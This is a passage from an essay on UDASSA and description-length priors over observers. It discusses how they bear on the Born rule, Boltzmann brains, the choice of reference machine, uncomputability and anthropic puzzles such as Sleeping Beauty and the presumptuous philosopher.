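The electrons in the example were equally likely to be up or down, so giving every branch the same weight matched the quantum probabilities. In quantum mechanics, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude (the Born rule). Suppose instead that each electron has a probability of 0.9 of being up and 0.1 of being down. There are still 1,024 branches, and a locator that names each with a ten-bit label still gives them all the same weight. The physicist should then expect about five downs, with only about a 5 percent chance of two or fewer. Under the Born rule that chance is 93 percent, and experiments agree with the Born rule.

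A collapse theory includes the Born rule in its laws, so an up result takes 0.15 bits to specify and a down result takes 3.3. Ten ups in a row take 1.5 bits instead of 10. A many-worlds theory matches this only if its locator also uses the Born rule.

Some people argue that branches must count equally, since the same sequences of results occur whatever the amplitudes are. Saibal (2022) replied to Bruce Kellett on the "everything" mailing list that nothing in quantum mechanics requires this. Even in classical physics, a situation such as a lottery can branch into outcomes with unequal probabilities. This answers an argument against the Born rule but doesn't show that the rule is correct.

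Christiano tried to explain the Born rule by treating it as part of a short locator. His locator computes the wave function at a given time and uses random bits to select one arrangement of matter, with probability proportional to its squared amplitude. It then reads the observer from that arrangement. A rival locator could use the size of the amplitude without squaring it. The world we see is typical of what Christiano's locator selects but very improbable under the rival. A hybrid could use the unsquared rule to find a physicist and switch to the squared rule when the experiment starts, but specifying the switch would take extra bits, just as specifying a law of nature that changed for one experiment would.

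Squares are also convenient to compute with, because quantum evolution always preserves their sum. Suppose two states have amplitudes 3/5 and 4/5, and the system evolves until the amplitudes are 1 and 0. The squares add up to 1 both before (9/25 + 16/25) and after, but the sum of the amplitudes falls from 7/5 to 1. The rival locator would therefore have to calculate a new total at every moment to turn its numbers into probabilities.

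Aaronson similarly argues in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* that once the evolution of the wave function has singled out the squares of the amplitudes, the probabilities can hardly be anything else. Alex Mennen sketched the mathematical reason in the discussion with Soares. If the amplitudes are real and their absolute values are raised to any power other than 2, the only linear changes that preserve the sum of the results are those that swap amplitudes or reverse their signs.

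This suggests that the Born rule is short, but doesn't prove that it is true. The evidence for that comes from observation. Commenters complained that Christiano had said only that the rule is simple and fits the data, and he granted that he had not explained why this rule holds and not another. Using the rule could still make a locator much shorter. A locator that stored a separate ten-bit frequency for each of a thousand kinds of experiment would need 10,000 bits for them, whereas one that used the Born rule could calculate them all from the wave function. Christiano also mentions Dai's suggestion that the unsquared rule might select only structures that are not conscious, but nobody has shown this.

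Another commenter objected that ten heads in a row have a shorter description than a mixed sequence, so UDASSA should predict too many simple sequences. The effect is real but small. Suppose someone has seen a thousand random-looking tosses, and the instruction "from now on, only heads" takes 25 bits. That instruction gets a weight of about one in 33 million, which hardly changes the ordinary 1 in 1,024 chance of ten heads. It would matter for a run of fifty heads, but by then most people would suspect that the coin was biased.

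A case from Soares is harder. A person has watched a million coin tosses, two thirds of them heads, and knows that they are in one of 2^2,000,000 simulations, which together contain every possible series of two million tosses. If we count simulations, the next toss has a 1/2 chance of heads. But a locator can use a code designed for a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time, which takes about 0.918 bits per toss. This saves about 82,000 bits on the first million tosses, so this locator contributes most of the person's measure, and UDASSA predicts heads with a probability of about 2/3. Soares suspects that quantum mechanics differs from this case. Anyone who answers 1/2 has to explain the difference, because quantum branches also contain every series of results, and we trust the Born rule because of past frequencies.

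### From one moment to the next

Soares mainly objects that the Born rule selects one observation but not a series of them. If a program samples the wave function afresh at every moment, its observer jumps at random between branches. If it keeps only the exact arrangement it sampled last, the particles' positions become perfectly definite and their momenta become random, which also gives bad predictions. One reply was to fix only the state of the observer's "eyeball" and let the rest of the wave function follow. That still requires rules for recognizing an eyeball and deciding which of its properties count as what it sees. Soares agrees that the problem is probably solvable, but says specialists haven't agreed on an answer.

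UDASSA partly avoids this difficulty because it needs only one observer-moment. A single sample can contain a brain with memories of a thousand experiments, and those memories will usually fit the Born rule. The difficulty returns when we try to predict what that observer will see next.

Randall's philosophy thesis, *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability* (2014), tries to connect the Born rule to program length more directly. He counts the programs that generate a conscious state instead of the branches that contain it. He relies on Gleason's theorem and offers no new proof of the rule. The theorem shows that squared amplitudes are the only consistent probabilities if the probability of a result doesn't depend on which alternatives the experimenter measures along with it.

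To get from programs to amplitudes, Randall assumes that the shortest code for a conscious state is a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites data as a sum of waves. He defends this partly by pointing out that quantum mechanics already has this form, which means he assumes much of what he should derive. Randall admits that his argument has many gaps and says a working simulation would be more convincing. Until someone builds one, the thesis shows at most that program counting might be compatible with the Born rule.

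As a test, Randall proposes that a description of the early universe should be much shorter than a description of a human brain on its own. Otherwise, a brain without a world would be more probable than a brain in one.

### Brains that form by chance

Some theories of the universe's far future predict brains with no world around them. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, defines a Boltzmann brain as a randomly formed configuration of matter that is conscious. In a universe that lasts long enough, drifting particles will occasionally form almost any arrangement. Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, notes that some leading cosmological models predict vast numbers of such brains, including physical duplicates of yours.

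*Boltzmann brains, like Doomsday, require no explaining* sets out the usual worry. If Boltzmann brains far outnumber ordinary ones, and each observer is a random draw from all observers, you should be very surprised not to be a Boltzmann brain. UDASSA weights the draw by program length instead of treating all observers equally, so large numbers alone don't make it likely that you are a Boltzmann brain.

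Carlsmith explains the idea with a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal, next to a library of all possible books of some greater length. The library contains many copies of *Hamlet*, but finding one takes about as many bits as writing out the play, while "the book on the pedestal" is a short instruction. So a program that prints *Hamlet* probably read the copy on the pedestal. In this analogy, the copy on the pedestal represents ordinary observers, and the copies in the library represent Boltzmann brains.

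The comparison works only if something like a pedestal gives ordinary observers shorter addresses than chance duplicates. Suppose a universe has V places, counting each moment separately, and one place in 2^N contains a chance duplicate of you. If every address is equally long, the duplicates have a total weight of 2^(−N) and the ordinary you has a weight of 1/V. The duplicates then outweigh the ordinary you once V exceeds 2^N, which is the situation that worries cosmologists.

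But a locator can count time from the Big Bang, so early dates take fewer bits than late ones. An address in the observable universe takes about 330 bits, however long the universe lasts afterwards. The duplicates still have a total weight of at most about 2^(−N), because a longer future adds empty places in the same proportion as duplicates. A brain has more than 10^26 atoms, so if chance must supply even one bit per atom, N is above 10^26. Some of the ordinary brain's details also depend on chance. But even if those details took one bit for each of its connections, or at most about 10^15 bits, the ordinary brain would take far fewer bits to locate than a duplicate.

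These are guesses about one kind of locator, and Carlsmith says he hasn't thought much about the argument. A locator could also search for a lone brain in empty space, which may be easier to recognize than one person in a crowd. Specifying which lone brain would then take about as many bits as listing the contents of its experience, if that experience is detailed. A very simple experience, such as a moment of darkness and silence, would need few bits, so the argument gives someone having it much less assurance. The argument also needs a short way to specify a position in space, and a very large universe may have no natural center to measure from.

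Boltzmann brains may not exist at all. According to *Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability*, our best current physics suggests that accelerating expansion brings the universe closer and closer to its lowest energy state, where almost nothing changes and no brains form. The post adds that we should also consider other possible laws. Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, the chance that the universe lasts 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most about 2^(−n), so it would be very unlikely to last long enough for the brains to form.

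In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll rejects this strategy entirely, arguing that theories with many Boltzmann brains are unacceptable and that choosing a probability distribution over observers only hides the problem without solving it. UDASSA's defenders can answer that they adopted their distribution for other reasons, before considering any cosmology. That answer is weaker for those who interpret an observer's measure as how much they care about that observer, because how much they care doesn't indicate which observer they are.

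Elga describes a loop that a good answer has to avoid. If you conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain, you should also conclude that your astronomical evidence is random noise, so you lose your reason for thinking you are one. If you decide instead that you are an ordinary observer, you can trust the evidence again, and it seems to imply that most of your duplicates are Boltzmann brains. Under UDASSA, you could still conclude that you are an ordinary observer, because the number of duplicates no longer determines which one you probably are. But Pittard challenges the assumption that such evidence is worrying only if it makes it fairly likely that you are a Boltzmann brain. If he is right, the doubt would remain even if the Boltzmann-brain duplicates had a tiny measure.

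## Does the answer depend on the choice of computer?

All these bit counts assume a particular reference machine. An instruction that takes 20 bits in one programming language may take 5 in another that has a built-in command for it. Defenders of description length usually reply that, by the invariance theorem, the counts from any two machines differ by at most a constant. This is a good defence for prediction but a much weaker one for comparing observers.

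### How far two machines can disagree

Suppose U and V are universal machines, and U can run any of V's programs after reading a fixed preamble of a bits that describes V. U can then print any object x by reading the preamble followed by V's shortest program for x, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a

In the same way, V can run U's programs after a preamble of b bits, so K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b. If c is the larger of a and b, then

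|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

This is the invariance theorem.

The preambles also limit how much the weights can differ. If we feed U with coin flips, the flips begin with V's preamble with probability 2^(−a), and from then on U behaves like V. So m_U(y) is at least 2^(−a) × m_V(y) for any observer y. By the same argument with the machines exchanged, m_U(x) is at most 2^b × m_V(x) for any observer x. Dividing one by the other gives

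m_U(x)/m_U(y) ≤ 2^(a+b) × m_V(x)/m_V(y)

A change of machine can multiply the ratio of two observers' weights by up to 2^(2c), because it may shorten one observer's description by c bits and lengthen the other's by c bits.

A small example reaches this limit. Two observers, Left and Right, are at opposite ends of a long row of cells. Machine A numbers the cells from the left and machine B from the right, but they are otherwise identical. On both machines, the locator "cell 1" takes 5 bits and the instruction "count from the other end" takes 20. That instruction is also the preamble that lets either machine run the other's programs, so c is 20.

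| Observer | Locator on A | Locator on B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 bits | 25 bits |
| Right | 25 bits | 5 bits |

If we count only these locators, Left has 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of Right on machine A, and the reverse is true on machine B. Switching machines therefore changes the ratio by a factor of 2^40, although neither machine looks stranger than the other.

For stranger machines, c can be arbitrarily large. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary computer and a string of a million coin flips, which almost certainly has no short program. He then defines a second computer that prints this string when its program is the single bit 0. If the program begins with 1, the second computer runs the rest as the ordinary computer would, so it is universal too. The string's weight is about 2^(−1,000,000) on the first computer and more than 1/2 on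 the second.

Even a small c can matter. Hutter's address for one person took 111 bits, and a c of 56 bits, or seven bytes of code, could reverse a 111-bit advantage.

If one observer's description is more than 2c bits shorter than another's on one machine, it is also shorter on the other. The argument that Boltzmann brains have little weight relies on the difference between at most about 10^15 bits and more than 10^26 bits, so it holds on any machine that anyone would seriously propose. But the answer to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle changed with a difference of one or two bits, and doubling a computer's thickness saved only one bit. Conclusions like these may not hold on a different machine.

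### Why more data does not help

For prediction, the constant matters little because it stays fixed while the record grows. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures a predictor's loss as −log₂ p bits each time it gives probability p to the bit that comes next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.15 bits. Suppose a predictor averages the forecasts of many others, and one of them starts with weight w. On any sequence, however long, the averaging predictor's total loss exceeds that one's by at most −log₂ w bits. If a change of machine divides the best predictor's starting weight by 2^1,000, this bound rises by 1,000 bits in total, which is negligible for a camera that records millions of bits a second.

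McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, show how strong this is by comparing a fair coin with a slightly unfair one. If the unfair coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, it is 1.02 times as likely as the fair coin to give one head, and about 400 million times as likely to give a thousand in a row. This factor grows without limit as the run gets longer, while the factor between two universal machines never exceeds a fixed limit.

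The defence is incomplete even for prediction, because the limit may be larger than the record we have. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a predictor that has seen a row of zeros. The program "always print 0" is shorter than "print ten 0s, then 1s" on a "natural" machine but longer on a "gruesome" one, where the predictor may expect a 1 next. Sterkenburg likewise points out that for a given sequence, the difference between two machines "can be literally anything" if we can choose the machines afterwards.

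With identical observers, the defence fails completely. By Bayes' rule, the odds that one is Left rather than Right after seeing some data are

odds after = odds before × P(data if Left) / P(data if Right)

If Left and Right have the same experiences, the last fraction is 1 for every new piece of data. After a million camera frames, the odds are still a million to one for Left on machine A and a million to one for Right on machine B. Neither observer can tell from what they see which machine was the better choice.

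Their experiences may differ later. Someone who used machine B and turns out to be Left then has one surprise of about 20 bits, which is trivial compared with a long record. But this doesn't help if someone has to act before the experiences differ, or if the experiences never do.

McQueen and Müller discuss a person who falls asleep expecting to be scanned and simulated as many slightly different copies. The person may badly want to know which copy they will wake up as, but no experiment that several people could check would test the probabilities. Müller's theory makes only predictions that hold for every universal machine, so it gives the sleeper no exact probabilities, only the rule of thumb that more compressible futures are more likely. In the example of the row, the choice of machine determines which end is easier to describe, so even the rule of thumb gives no answer.

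### The search for a natural machine

Finding an objectively right machine would remove the problem. Müller tried to express mathematically why his computer with the built-in string looks unnatural. It can imitate the ordinary computer with 1 extra bit, but the ordinary computer needs a million extra bits to imitate it. He therefore proposed that natural computers are those that others can easily imitate.

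To measure this, he imagined a random walk among all universal computers. Feeding a computer one bit of input in effect turns it into another computer, one that handles all further input as the first would after that bit. The walk feeds in random bits and moves only to computers that are still universal. If each computer had a stable long-run frequency, that frequency would measure how natural the computer is. One could then average a string's weight over all computers, and the result would not depend on choosing any single computer.

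Müller proved that no such stable frequencies exist. The walk may reach a computer that reads one bit and returns to an ordinary computer only if the bit is 0. Otherwise the walk moves to a computer that reads two bits and returns only if both are 0, then to one that reads three bits, and so on. Once the walk reaches the first of these computers, its chance of never returning is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29 percent. Some restricted sets of computers do have stable frequencies, but someone has to choose the set.

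Müller also gave a more general reason to expect failure. For every computer there is another that performs the same computations but renames the outputs, for example by exchanging 0s and 1s. A method that treats all computers alike would have to give a string the same probability as each of its infinitely many possible names, and those probabilities would add up to more than 1. In his physical example, one physicist describes a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first, another lists the velocities first, and the two descriptions can differ in complexity. Observer-moments have the same problem, since UDASSA encodes them as scans in "some standard format" that nobody has specified.

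Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His argument is convincing for methods that use only the theory of computation. One could still favour machines that are easy to build from transistors, but that choice relies on the physics of our world, which the universal distribution was supposed to help us discover. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

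Sterkenburg's work suggests that a machine is another way of writing down a prior. He shows that varying the machine gives the same class of universal distributions as listing the hypotheses and varying their starting weights. His earlier paper, *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), shows that one also gets this class by feeding the machines with a biased coin instead of a fair one. If the coin gives a 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35, while a shorter program of two 0s has a probability of only 0.01. The rule that each extra bit halves a program's weight therefore depends on how one chooses to present the distribution.

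Sterkenburg uses such results to criticize a supposed proof of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Universal predictors succeed because they give some weight to every computable hypothesis, and it isn't clear what the preference for short programs adds. He had already concluded in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that the argument doesn't justify the principle. This criticism is more serious for a theory of observers than for a theory of prediction, because a predictor can succeed with almost any positive starting weights, while the comparison between Left and Right depends only on those weights.

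### Choosing a machine to suit one's values

If measure is a degree of existence, at most one machine can assign the true values. Finney inferred in 2005 that one particular machine must create everything that exists. He hoped one machine would someday turn out to be the obvious unit, with all others as variants, though he admitted this might sound unlikely.

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, gave up that hope. There are infinitely many universal machines, and so infinitely many universal distributions. To use one as an objective measure, we would need a uniquely suitable machine, and Dai wrote that we don't even know what a justification for choosing one would look like.

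Dai had also come to think that no objective measure was necessary. In the first part of his argument, which he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, a mad scientist keeps you as a computer simulation and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. Every copy then guesses whether the die landed on 0, and the scientist supports your family if the guess is right. The ten equally likely results contain 100 copies in total, 91 of them in the result where the die lands on 0, so counting copies makes 0 very probable. But Dai would answer "no", because that helps your family in nine cases out of ten.

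A commenter objected that UDASSA might not favour 0, because picking out one of 91 copies takes extra bits. Even so, the example shows that a person can decide by weighing outcomes, without knowing which copy they are. Dai concluded that these weights can express how much someone cares about each outcome, so people who use machine A and people who use machine B may simply have different values. Neth makes a similar point about belief, saying that the problem doesn't surprise subjective Bayesians because they already accept that a prior reflects personal assumptions.

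This reply works, but it leaves the theory with far fewer implications. For any finite list of observers, someone can build a universal machine that ranks them in any order by giving each a short code, just as Müller did for his random string. A person who wants to favour their own relatives can therefore find a machine that does so. Description length alone imposes no ranking on a finite group of observers, and any limits must come from further judgments about which machines are reasonable. For those who read measure as a degree of existence, the dependence on the machine remains an objection of principle.

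### Nobody can find the shortest locator

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, description length would still be uncomputable. If an algorithm could calculate it, a program could use that algorithm to go through all strings in order and print the first whose description length exceeds a million bits. That program might be only 10,000 bits long, but it would then be a description of the string, contradicting the claim that the string needs more than a million bits. The same contradiction arises for locators, which have a world's history as an extra input.

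If a 400-bit locator finds an observer, the shortest one takes at most 400 bits, and a computer can look for a shorter one by running all shorter programs for a fixed time. But some of those programs may still be running when the time is up, and one of them might eventually print the right data. To show that Left is easier to find than Right, we need a short locator for Left, which the search can supply, and a proof that Right has none as short, which it can't.

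The weights raise the same difficulty. The estimate of each observer's weight can only rise as more programs finish, but the ratio between two observers' estimates may go up or down at any stage. Sterkenburg notes the same weakness in the predictions of Solomonoff's method. Successive estimates approach these predictions in the limit, but a later estimate need not be better than an earlier one.

This is a practical limit, though no faster computer will remove it. The weights are still well defined once the machine is fixed, and Neth quotes Solomonoff's reply that they can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for practical methods to approximate. Finney worried that if measure affects what we experience, then we experience the effects of an uncomputable formula, which would mean interacting with actual infinities. A defender could answer that the weights can be true without anything in nature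 calculating them. People who interpret measure as a degree of care have a different problem, because they can't work out exactly how much they care about anyone.

Neth argues that the gold-standard reply conflicts with the usual reply about machines. Defenders say that different machines agree in the long run and that we can use computable approximations in practice, but these approximations need not agree in the long run. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to defeat any computable predictor by repeatedly computing which bit it rates as more likely to come next and writing down the other one. A program can do this, so the result is a computable pattern that the predictor never learns.

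Neth's simplest case is a predictor that always gives each bit probability 1/2. If ties are resolved as 0, Putnam's method produces only zeros. Another computable predictor could easily learn this pattern, and the two would disagree forever. One could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, but then each would be unable to learn some computable patterns, which defeats the purpose of a universal method. A defender can also say that the uncomputable distribution is their real prior and that the approximation only helps them report it. Neth doubts that any physical agent can have a prior it can't compute.

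This dilemma adds little for identical observers, since data could not distinguish between them anyway. It mainly affects people who accept the arbitrary choice of machine because they expect experience to correct it.

### Worlds that no program describes

Another objection is that the universal distribution rules out some worlds. In Dai (2005), *is induction unformalizable?*, aliens offer to sell humanity halting oracles, black boxes that determine whether any given program will ever halt. No computer can do this for every program, so the physics behind the boxes would be uncomputable. Scientists test a free sample and find no errors. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses UDASSA, so it gives halting oracles a probability of zero. It insists that the sample has been right by chance and forbids the sale.

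One reply to Dai was that the AI could believe in a more limited box, which handles only programs of up to S bits. Dai calculated that the AI would give such a box a probability of about 2^(−S), because knowing which of these programs halt is equivalent to knowing the first S binary digits of the probability that a random program halts, and no program much shorter than S bits can print those digits. Even if the box has been right about every program of up to 1,000 bits, the AI gives it only a 2^(−100) chance of handling programs of up to 1,100 bits, while a human scientist would be far more willing to trust it.

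The people who tested the box would still have some weight under UDASSA, because a program can always store a finite list of correct answers. But the distribution excludes a world in which the box keeps working without limit. This objection concerns what the theory allows to exist, so more computing power would not answer it.

Finney first replied that anyone who believes in the universal distribution should conclude that the aliens are cheating. The trick might need an astronomically large computer, but a real oracle would need an infinite process. A day later he listed the oracles among the distribution's problems, because giving them zero probability seems reasonable only if we are absolutely certain that they can't exist. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued that a finite mind can never distinguish something uncomputable from something too hard for it to compute. Even if so, the AI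 in the story also assigns a tiny probability to the next hundred bits of success, and experience can test that prediction.

A stronger reference machine doesn't solve the problem. If the machine has a halting oracle, its distribution still gives zero weight to an oracle that tells whether programs for that machine will halt. Sterkenburg finds the same pattern in prediction, where Putnam's argument applies again at each higher level of computability. Dai also tried measuring an object by the length of its description in set theory, which covers far more than computation does. But this requires choosing a set theory, and it still gives no weight to a device that could decide every statement of set theory.

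One could reserve some probability for uncomputable worlds and use the universal distribution only for the rest. An observer could then take the aliens' box seriously, but would need another way to divide the reserved probability among the uncomputable worlds and the observers in them.

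## Should you expect to be the observer who is easiest to find?

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine and could calculate the length of every locator, they would still have to decide whether to base their beliefs on those lengths. If two people have identical experiences and one has a locator ten bits shorter, should both be about a thousand times more confident of being that person than of being the other?

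### Why predictions need a locator

You can't predict what you will see from the probabilities of possible worlds alone. In Carlsmith's example, Bob sees red and Sally sees blue in the same world. Even if you are certain that this world is real, you need a probability of being Bob to predict which color you will see. Solomonoff induction supplies one because its hypotheses are programs that output observations, and a program that outputs Bob's red must contain the information needed to find Bob. So if the shortest programs consist of a world and a locator, anyone who predicts this way already gives more weight to shorter locators.

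Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, gave an example in which the length of the world program alone is a bad guide. Writing in October, he compared three universes, each with infinitely many people whose observations so far match ours. In the ordinary universe, the known laws of physics continue to hold. In the second, they change on November 1, which takes extra bits to state. The third is an endless uniform gas in which a chance fluctuation has produced surroundings like ours that will dissolve on November 1. The gas is simpler than the ordinary universe, so a preference for simple worlds would favor it. But locating one such fluctuation takes an enormous number of bits, as with Boltzmann brains, so the ordinary universe is favored once those bits are counted.

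These arguments show that people who use Solomonoff induction are committed to unequal weights, but not that the weights are right. Someone who finds the results absurd could use a different method for self-location.

### Infinitely many observers

Observers can't all be equally likely in a world with infinitely many of them. If each gets the same probability, the total is zero or infinity, not 1. Carlsmith imagines that God tosses a coin and creates people in numbered rooms, a million identical people on heads and infinitely many on tails. Under SIA, a person in one of the rooms becomes certain of tails but can't divide that certainty equally among the rooms. Suppose instead that the locator contains the room number, written in the prefix-free code used earlier for counting computers, which takes 1 bit for the number 1, 3 bits each for 2 and 3, and so on. All the rooms after the millionth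 then add only about one part in a million to the total weight, so heads and tails remain almost equally likely.

This is a real advantage, but weighting by program length isn't the only method that has it. Weights that halved with every light year from some chosen point would also have a finite total if each region held a limited number of people. We may not need exact weights either. Tomasik suggests in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that indifference among observers who can't tell themselves apart may be enough for some conclusions about infinite worlds, including the validation of certain scientific discoveries.

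The infinite case does not prove that ten identical people should have unequal weights. Carlsmith thinks, though, that it would be ad hoc to treat people equally only in finite worlds. Under that rule, one would have to know whether the row of rooms ever ends before comparing any two rooms.

Weighting by length also limits how much a large population can favor a theory. In Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists are about to test two equally simple theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the test is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. *The Presumptuous Philosopher, self-locating information, and Solomonoff induction* adds an engineer, who objects that larger numbers take more bits to write. If person number n has a weight of about 1/n, a trillion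 copies have only about 28 times the weight of one. A commenter pointed out that this estimate leaves out the bits that mark where each number ends. In the prefix-free code above, one copy has a weight of 1/2 and infinitely many have a total weight of 1, so extra copies can at most double a theory's weight. Another commenter gave all the copies numbers of equal length. Each of a trillion copies then needs 40 bits, which cancels the effect of how many copies there are.

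### Learning the right rule

The universal distribution also gives some weight to every computable rule for self-location. One rule may pick uniformly from all observers, as under SSA, and another from all places. An observer who starts with too much confidence in a bad rule might therefore learn a better one.

Suppose a machine copies you every night, one copy wakes in room 1 and the other in room 2, and every copy remembers its earlier rooms. One rule gives room 1 a probability of 3/4, and another gives it 1/2 but takes 20 more bits to state. Most copies will remember seeing each room about equally often, and after about a hundred nights they should prefer the even rule although it is longer. Carlsmith replies that people can get the same benefit by dividing their confidence between SIA and SSA, without using the universal distribution. He seems to be right. The argument for the even rule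 also depends on counting the copies equally, because the few copies that remember room 1 three quarters of the time have most of the weight under the uneven rule.

### Soul magnetism

Carlsmith uses the term "soul magnetism" for the idea that, among identical people, you are more likely to be some than others. He pictures God throwing a soul into the world, where people with short locators pull it more strongly than others do.

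In Carlsmith's example, God creates a million identical people in numbered white rooms, and the locator specifies a room by its number in binary. His programs use an alphabet of three symbols instead of two, so each extra symbol divides a program's weight by 3. The number 1 takes one symbol and 10 takes four (1010), so the person in room 1 has 3³, or 27, times the weight of the person in room 10. The number 1,000,000 takes 20 symbols, so the person in room 1 has more than a billion times the weight of the person in room 1,000,000.

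The people in the rooms are equally real and have the same brains and experiences. Carlsmith sees no reason why a room's short number should make anyone expect to be in it. If measure is a degree of existence, soul magnetism is a large claim about how the world works, supported only by the method that produced it. Reading measure as care avoids this claim, but then someone has to defend caring 27 times as much about the person in room 1.

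Carlsmith turns the complaint into a bet. God wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, and each time you have no memory of any other awakening. Each awakening cares only about itself. In binary, 2 is 10, which has one more symbol than 1, so you give room 1 a probability of 75 percent and room 2 a probability of 25 percent. Someone offers you $30 if you are in room 1, on condition that you pay $70 if you are in room 2. The bet seems to be worth

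0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5

so both awakenings accept it. One wins $30, the other loses $70, and together they are $40 poorer every time God repeats the experiment. If he relabels the rooms 0 and 1, the two numbers are equally long, the bet is worth −$20, and both awakenings refuse it.

A defender of the weighting can answer that the loss falls on an awakening with little weight. Objecting that half of all awakenings are in room 2 assumes that awakenings count equally, which is the point in dispute. But if the two awakenings share a bank account, the balance falls by $40 whatever their weights, so they would do better to ignore the weights.

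The 75 percent figure and the effect of relabeling count only against a locator that uses room numbers, but every prior that weights a finite group of identical people unequally makes them willing to accept bets that lose money for the group. Suppose one of two identical people has r times the weight of the other. A bet that pays the higher-weighted person $1 and costs the other any amount between $1 and $r will look good to both, but together they will lose money. To exploit this, the person offering the bet must know whose locator is shorter.

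Perhaps actual locators give people more even weights than room numbers do. Carlsmith doubts this, because every additional symbol greatly reduces a locator's weight, whatever the symbol describes, and the shortest locators contribute most of the sum. More even weights would also weaken the answer to the presumptuous philosopher. If each of a million copies has at least half the weight of a lone observer in an equally simple world, together they have at least 500,000 times that observer's weight. A locator that draws evenly from the n copies in each world avoids both problems by giving each copy a share of 1/n, but this amounts to adopting SSA.

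Nelson, who liked UDASSA as a theory of what we observe, worried about its effect on behavior. He relayed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, in which you might spend resources on a unique arrow pointing at yourself so that a shorter program could find you. Dai replied that someone could prefer having such an arrow without thinking it worth the resources, and that nobody knows how much measure it would add. But if the arrow shortened the program by ten bits, it would multiply your measure by 1,024, so Dai's reply works best if the reduction is small. Some landmark would have this effect under almost any length-based prior, although which kind depends on the locator.

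### A series of bets over chocolate

*Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* describes bets from which nobody gains, whichever way a coin lands. Omega, the usual name for a being with superhuman knowledge in such puzzles, tosses the coin to decide whether to copy you. If a copy needs one extra bit to specify, you should give probability 1/2 to being uncopied and 1/4 to being each of the two copies. Omega then offers everyone two deals involving chocolate bars, shoots one of the copies if there are any, and offers the survivors a third deal without telling them how the coin landed.

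| Deal | Uncopied person | Copy that survives | Copy that dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Second | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Third | −2 | +2.1 | (dead) |
| Total | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the first two deals look good. The third also looks good if the extra bit is no longer needed after one copy dies, so that the survivor is equally likely to be the remaining copy or to be uncopied.

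A commenter objected that survival is evidence of being uncopied, because an uncopied person was certain to survive while each of two copies had only a 1/2 chance. The probability of being uncopied therefore rises to 2/3, and the third deal has an expected loss of 0.63 bars. Another commenter considered a locator that uses coordinates, which gives all three possibilities equal starting weight, so everyone refuses the first deal.

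These replies are good if the predictor's hypotheses cover a whole history of observations. UDASSA is more vulnerable to the bets because it weights each observer-moment separately. If the shortest locator is "the living person with this history", the extra bit does disappear when one copy dies, and no rule requires the probabilities before and after the death to be consistent. So the bets are an argument against combining that locator with separate weights for each moment, but not against every length-based prior.

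### Hats, primes and pigeons

Applying any of this to a real case requires guessing the shortest locator, and an example from Carlsmith shows how little guidance there is for that guess. God tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, creates ten identical people in ten rooms. The rooms are labeled with the first ten prime numbers from left to right and have larger and larger hats from right to left. A pigeon sits on every second hat, singing a Britney Spears song, with each song less popular than the last. The third pigeon from the right will later invent artificial general intelligence. If the coin lands tails, God creates 90 similar rooms, but the pigeons have double-thick neurons made of gold.

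Under SIA, the probability of heads is 1/10, because 10 of the 100 possible people live in the heads world. Under SSA, it is 1/2. UDASSA gives no answer until we know whether the shortest locator uses the primes, the hats, the songs or something else. If the two worlds have equally long programs, locating people by coordinates would give about 1/10, drawing evenly from the people in each world would give 1/2, and counting the rooms from one end in the prefix-free code would give 0.48.

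Since nobody knows which of the ten people in the heads world is easiest to find, one could give each a probability of 1/10. Carlsmith accepts that this makes the theory look more normal, but it provides no obvious default for heads against tails, or for a world with infinitely many rooms. He contrasts it with a quick estimate of how far a negative Covid test should change your mind. That estimate simplifies the full Bayesian calculation, but nobody knows how to do the calculation that a guess about the shortest locator would simplify.

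Every length-based prior has this problem, because no general method can find the shortest program. The problem matters less when the lengths differ greatly, as they seem to between Boltzmann brains and ordinary brains.

People who accept the method disagree even about the much simpler Sleeping Beauty puzzle. *Solomonoff induction and Sleeping Beauty* argues that heads should get probability 1/3. Beauty wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. "Heads" identifies one awakening with one bit, and "Tuesday" identifies another. The remaining awakening takes two bits, but it can be described as either "tails and Monday" or "Monday and tails". Each description has a weight of 1/4, so this awakening has a total weight of 1/2, the same as each of the other two.

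But this count includes only the shortest descriptions. Suppose the locator's first bit determines whether it specifies the coin or the day first. If the coin comes first, the heads awakening has a weight of 1/2. If the day comes first, that awakening is described as "Monday, heads" and has a weight of 1/4. The average is 3/8, which is neither of the usual answers.

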